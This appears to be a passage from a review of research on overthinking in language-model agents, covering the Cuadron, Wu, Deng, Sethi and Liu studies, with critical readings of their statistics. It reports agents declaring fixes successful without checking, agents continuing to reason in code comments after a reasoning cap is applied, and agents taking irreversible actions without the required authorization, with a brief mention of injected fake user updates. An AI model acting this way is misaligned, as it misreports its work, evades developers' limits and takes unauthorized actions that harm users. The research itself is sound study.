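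Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the first large study, *The Danger of Overthinking*. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They report testing 19 models, though their table lists 17. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects. The agent has to find the fault and change the code, which it can run as it works.

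Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" for the neglect of feedback, as in the first section. They argue that an unlimited budget wouldn't cure it, because the agent's world model would still be incomplete or inaccurate. They found three patterns in the agents' logs:

- In *analysis paralysis*, the agent writes ever more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- In *rogue actions*, the agent meets an error and then issues several actions at once, each of which depends on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first worked.
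- In *premature disengagement*, the agent ends the task because its own reasoning tells it that the fix works or that the problem is hopeless.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 4,000 logs from 0 to 10, using instructions that described the three patterns. Cuadron and colleagues tried to avoid the word "overthinking" because the model's existing associations with it might affect the scores, but the answer format still included a field called "overthinking_score". They also didn't tell the model whether the agent had solved the problem. Four experts scored 20 of the logs, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

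Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and non-reasoning models 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. The share solved fell by 7.9 percentage points with each extra point among reasoning models, and by 15.9 among non-reasoning models. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that non-reasoning models suffer more because they were not trained to handle long chains of reasoning.

They also used the score to choose between runs. OpenAI's o1 has a setting for reasoning effort, and a low-effort run cost much less than a high-effort one. So they ran o1 two or three times on each problem at low effort and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score.

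| Setting for o1 | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one run | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, lowest-scoring of two runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, lowest-scoring of three runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| High effort, one run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Picking one of two cheap runs at random would solve 21.0% on average, so the score helps to find the better run. But with 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so the last three rows are too close to rank. The $800 is the price of two runs and seems to leave out the cost of the judge, which has to read both logs. The method throws away some of the runs in which an agent overthought, but it doesn't stop any agent from overthinking.

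A larger improvement came from native function calling, in which the model issues tool calls in a dedicated format instead of writing them into ordinary text. With function calling, o1 at high effort solved 47.7% of the problems instead of 29.1%, and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. On a separate test of multi-turn tool use, function calling raised o1's result only from 36% to 41%. Cuadron and colleagues accept that function calling alone can't explain the larger gain. A model that struggles with the tool format might fail more often and also look to the judge as if it were ignoring its tools.

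### What the overthinking score measures

The link between overthinking and failure is a correlation. A hard problem could lead an agent both to write long plans and to fail, and a weak model might do both on most problems. Model size is a likely confounder. In the two families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, smaller models had higher overthinking scores, and smaller models are usually worse at programming anyway. The regressions don't separate the effect of overthinking from the effect of model size.

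The score also combines opposite failures. An agent that declares success without applying its fix gets a 10, although most people would say it had thought too little. An agent that applies the same failed fix three times gets a 0, because it waits for the error message each time. A high score therefore shows that the agent neglected feedback, but not that it thought for long.

The results for o1 suggest that reasoning at length is different from reasoning instead of acting, since an agent can reason at length and then run the test. Its average overthinking score was lower at high reasoning effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77). Cuadron and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but if each average covers all 500 problems, it is about 1.8 standard errors, which is borderline. OpenAI also hides o1's reasoning, so the judge had to go by what the agent visibly did.

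Training a model to reason doesn't always raise its score. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.28, and its ordinary counterpart of similar size, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 2.31.

Some of the paper's claims overstate the results in its tables. It describes the scores of reasoning models as "nearly three times" those of other models, but the averages are 3.5 and 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6. It also reports that o1 scores 35% higher at low effort than at high effort, but the two averages differ by 14%. The Qwen2.5 models average 5.0 in one table, more than twice the average for all non-reasoning models in another, so the two tables probably cover different sets of models.

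All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The study shows that language-model agents can neglect feedback in recognizable ways, but its averages are poor evidence of how often current agents do so.

### Stopping a model in mid-thought

A developer's cap on a model's reasoning works like the rover's timer, and it is useful only if the model can give a reasonable answer when the cap takes effect. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* on programming problems and on mathematics ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. They let a model finish its reasoning, cut that reasoning to between 10% and 90% of its full length, inserted an interruption, and had the model continue from there.

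Wu and colleagues got their main results from Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, three open-weight models from 2025. The test requires access to a model's reasoning while it is under way, which companies with closed models don't offer. As a substitute, they turned off the internal reasoning of GPT-5.4-Mini, a newer closed model, and had it write its reasoning as part of its answer. All the main failures appeared there too, but Wu and colleagues warn that this doesn't test how the model normally reasons.

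A hard stop closed the reasoning section so that the model had to answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the length of reasoning before the stop, as one would expect of an anytime algorithm. There were a few exceptions with Magistral, which sometimes gave slightly better answers after a late stop than with no stop. For the three main models, a hard stop reduced accuracy mostly on competition problems of medium difficulty. It made almost no difference on the easiest problems and little on the hardest, which the models usually got wrong anyway.

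But the models often didn't stop. After an early hard stop on a difficult problem, the answer could be up to ten times as long as usual, because the model continued its reasoning there. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one programming task, the model had to find which roads in a network were essential to the shortest route. It began its program, then filled the comments with a long argument about how to identify them, and wrote more than once that it was stuck. Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter stop, in which they began the answer themselves in the required format. This tended to make answers in mathematics shorter and less accurate, but it had little effect in programming because the model could still reason in the comments.

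The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. One question said that Caroline is three times older than Ben, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Chris is 4. After the stop, the model first gave Caroline's age as 12, so a user who needed an answer at once would have taken a wrong one. It then worked through the problem step by step and changed its answer to 24, which is correct.

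Like anytime algorithms, these models usually give better answers the longer they think, but they have no answer stored when they are stopped. The rover's planner can return its best route immediately, while a reasoning model still has to compose an answer and may do much of its thinking as it writes. Charts of accuracy against reasoning length usually omit this extra work, so they understate how much computation a model uses when stopped early. A developer could get closer to a true anytime algorithm by asking the model for a short answer at intervals and storing the latest one, though each request would use more tokens.

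The cut points are also a problem for a performance profile, because we can't know where 30% of a model's reasoning ends until the model has finished. Wu and colleagues found the same general pattern when they regrouped their results by absolute length. However, the method needs a complete run to cut back, so we can learn little from it about a model that would never have stopped by itself.

### Asking a model to hurry

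A gentler way to interrupt a model is to ask it to answer soon but let it continue reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after such a request, while Magistral changed little. A model that had almost finished when the request came sometimes wrote more than it would have otherwise, because it spent tokens responding to the request.

Hurrying did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy fell by up to 30% on AIME and programming problems, largely because some models ended their reasoning almost at once. Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define as using less than 1% of the remaining context before closing the reasoning. The table gives the panic rate for GPT-OSS-20B.

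| Share of reasoning done when the request comes | AIME | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

In one example, GPT-OSS was solving a lottery problem in which 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and one of those 115 wins the grand prize. A player who wins something therefore has a 1 in 115 chance of having won the grand prize. The model had already counted the 115 draws, which was nearly all the work, when the request to hurry arrived. It then set up the right division but got 1 in 105 and gave a wrong final answer, an error it could have caught by checking that one line.

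In Wu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version (52.8% against 30.7%), so a bigger model isn't necessarily easier to hurry. The wording of the request may partly explain the panic. They inserted it in the model's own voice, as a statement that it would now finish promptly, and a model that reads this as its own decision may be more likely to stop.

Models that reason more briefly have the same problem. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, which has a model write compact notes instead of full reasoning. When the request came at the 30% point on AIME problems, the panic rate was 13.1%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning. After a hard stop at the same point, answers to programming problems were still more than six times their usual length.

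### New information during a thought

More reasoning can't supply a fact that the question leaves out. Wu and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues (2025), who gave reasoning models questions with a missing premise. The models wrote two to four times as much as usual. Their reasoning often raised the possibility early on that something was missing, but then cycled through doubts and new hypotheses instead of stating the problem. This is close to endless deliberation, and pointing out the missing premise would have been a better response.

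Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a correction arrives while the model is reasoning. They altered each problem, let the model begin, and then inserted a correction that restored the original. For example, a problem might first give the equal sides of a triangle as 10 units long, and the correction would change them to 8. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. When it came 30% of the way through the reasoning, about 80% of the resulting errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model treats the correction as doubtful and continues with the altered problem. This happened even though the models were instructed to expect and use updates.

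After the correction, Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence in the model's voice stating that it had verified the update and would now revise its reasoning. This solved the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the AIME and programming sets. In most cases the model also needed fewer tokens than if it had started over.

The model had not verified anything. An agent that browses the web may read text written by a stranger but presented as an update from its user, so it should doubt some of what it reads. It needs a reliable way to tell which updates to trust, and the inserted sentence doesn't provide one. The experiment also used single problems without tools. Wu and colleagues expect their findings to extend to agents that take many steps, but they haven't tested this.

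### Training an agent to decide when to plan

Developers can train a model to regulate its own planning instead of interrupting it from outside. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called SR²AM that decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one, or act without planning. A plan describes the current situation, some proposed actions, and the result the agent expects from each. The language model itself serves as the world model.

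For the main version, Deng and colleagues collected reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model marked the turns that needed a plan and wrote each plan in the required form. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 10,787 of these examples, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the answer and format were correct. It included no penalty for the length of the reasoning, so the agent was not learning to weigh the gain from a thought against the computation it uses, as the value of computation requires.

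On eleven tests of mathematics, science, data tables and web research, SR²AM got 71.3% right on average and used 5,518 tokens of reasoning per task. MiroThinker, an agent of the same size without such a mechanism, got 74.2% right but used 11,295 tokens, about twice as many. GPT-5.4, a much larger model released in 2026, got 78.3% right with the same tools.

Deng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered, and tested the resulting versions on 330 questions, three times each.

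| Version | Reasoning tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent, before reinforcement learning | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Unable to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| No limit on how far it plans in web tasks | 4,829 | 65.3% |
| Structured plans only, no free reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
| Trained on DeepSeek's original reasoning | 3,844 | 65.3% |
| Complete agent, after reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8% |

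The option to skip planning saved about a tenth of the tokens. But the model that imitated DeepSeek's original reasoning used even fewer and was only 1.3 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. Without free reasoning, accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

The agent also seldom chose to skip planning, doing so on 15.6% of turns before reinforcement learning and 13.6% afterwards. Plan length changed more, with plans of two or more steps rising from 5.3% to 14.9% of turns. Deng and colleagues report that the agent still occasionally planned too much on simple tasks.

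The stronger evidence for regulated planning comes from a smaller version of SR²AM with 8 billion parameters. Over 400 steps of reinforcement learning, Deng and colleagues compared it with the same base model reasoning freely. The free-reasoning model's outputs kept getting longer, but its accuracy peaked halfway through training and then fell. By the end, 22.4% of its runs overflowed the context window, which is about the closest these experiments come to endless deliberation. SR²AM rarely overflowed the window. It finished with 56.2% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the free-reasoning model, and used about a third fewer tokens.

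That comparison may overstate SR²AM's advantage, because SR²AM had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning began, while the free reasoner seems to have started from the ordinary base model. When Deng and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on worked examples from the same teacher, without reinforcement learning, the advantage was 1.2 to 3.5 points.

### Thinking until the proposals agree

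Another approach needs no training. In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) had a program prompt a language model for two proposals for the agent's next action. If they matched, the agent acted. Otherwise, the program kept prompting for more until at least three quarters of the proposals agreed or it reached a limit of four or eight proposals.

On 50 school mathematics problems, the version with a limit of four requests averaged 2.68 requests per problem and got 82% right, the same as a program that always made four. Its rules allow only two or four requests per problem, so the first two answers must have differed on 17 of the 50.

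On 30 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it in the fridge, the agent with a rule to limit its thinking again matched the program that always asked four times, and made 39% fewer requests. But an agent that asked only once per action did just as well with even fewer requests, 5.9 per task compared with 15.1 for the agent with the rule. All three succeeded on 36.7% of the tasks, so the extra thinking didn't improve the success rate here. Sethi used one small, older model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and notes that it may have been too weak for more sampling to help.

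The rule also has a weakness that Fredkin's paradox would predict. Disagreement among the proposals shows that the model is unsure what to do, but not that the choice matters. If two rooms are equally good places to look, the proposals will keep differing and the agent will keep asking until it reaches the limit.

### Asking, searching or committing too soon

An agent that cuts its deliberation short may take an action it can't undo. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), Liu, Jiao and colleagues studied agents with four options at each turn: ask the user a question, look something up, take a reversible action, or commit to an irreversible one. The agents worked in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for testing how language models use tools.

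Logs normally show only the outcome of the option an agent chose. Liu and colleagues therefore copied the environment at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to take each permitted option for one turn, and then let it finish the task in its own way. They scored each result by its success, minus penalties for interactions and for critical errors, which are irreversible actions taken without the required authorization. This gives a direct estimate of the value of another question or search at a given moment.

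They used the results to train a controller, SURE-Act, that chooses among the four options. They then measured 18 rules for choosing against the best single option in each set of test tasks. The table includes six of these rules.

| Rule | Score relative to the best single option |
|---|---|
| SURE-Act | +0.009 |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Always take a reversible action | −0.039 |
| Choose at random | −0.063 |
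| Always ask the user | −0.165 |
| Always commit | −0.210 |

Always committing came last of the 18 rules, well below choosing at random. Always asking came second to last, so the agent can also lose a lot by seeking information it doesn't need. A rule that always searched did almost as well as the trained controller, and the difference is so small that the controller's advantage is uncertain on new kinds of task.

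When the controller stayed in charge throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the agent's overall score fell by 0.071. Liu and colleagues had measured what happens when the controller steps in once and the agent then continues alone, so they couldn't predict the effect of constant intervention from their data.

A simple stopping rule hands control back to the agent for the rest of the task when the controller proposes the same option three times in a row. With this rule, the controller stepped in at about 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034 instead of falling. On 89 new families of tasks, agents based on three sizes of Qwen3, a model family from 2025, gained between 0.022 and 0.058. For two of the three sizes, the gain could be due to the particular tasks in the test. Waiting for five identical proposals instead of three removed the gain on the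 new tasks.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right option. Liu and colleagues couldn't show that the controller did better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often. When they repeated their measurements three times, the best option changed at 345 of the 725 decision points the repeats shared. This means that much of the data the controller learned from may have been noise.

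In every test of the controller with the stopping rule where Liu and colleagues report critical errors separately, those errors increased along with the scores. The researchers describe the result as an improvement in competence, not in safety.
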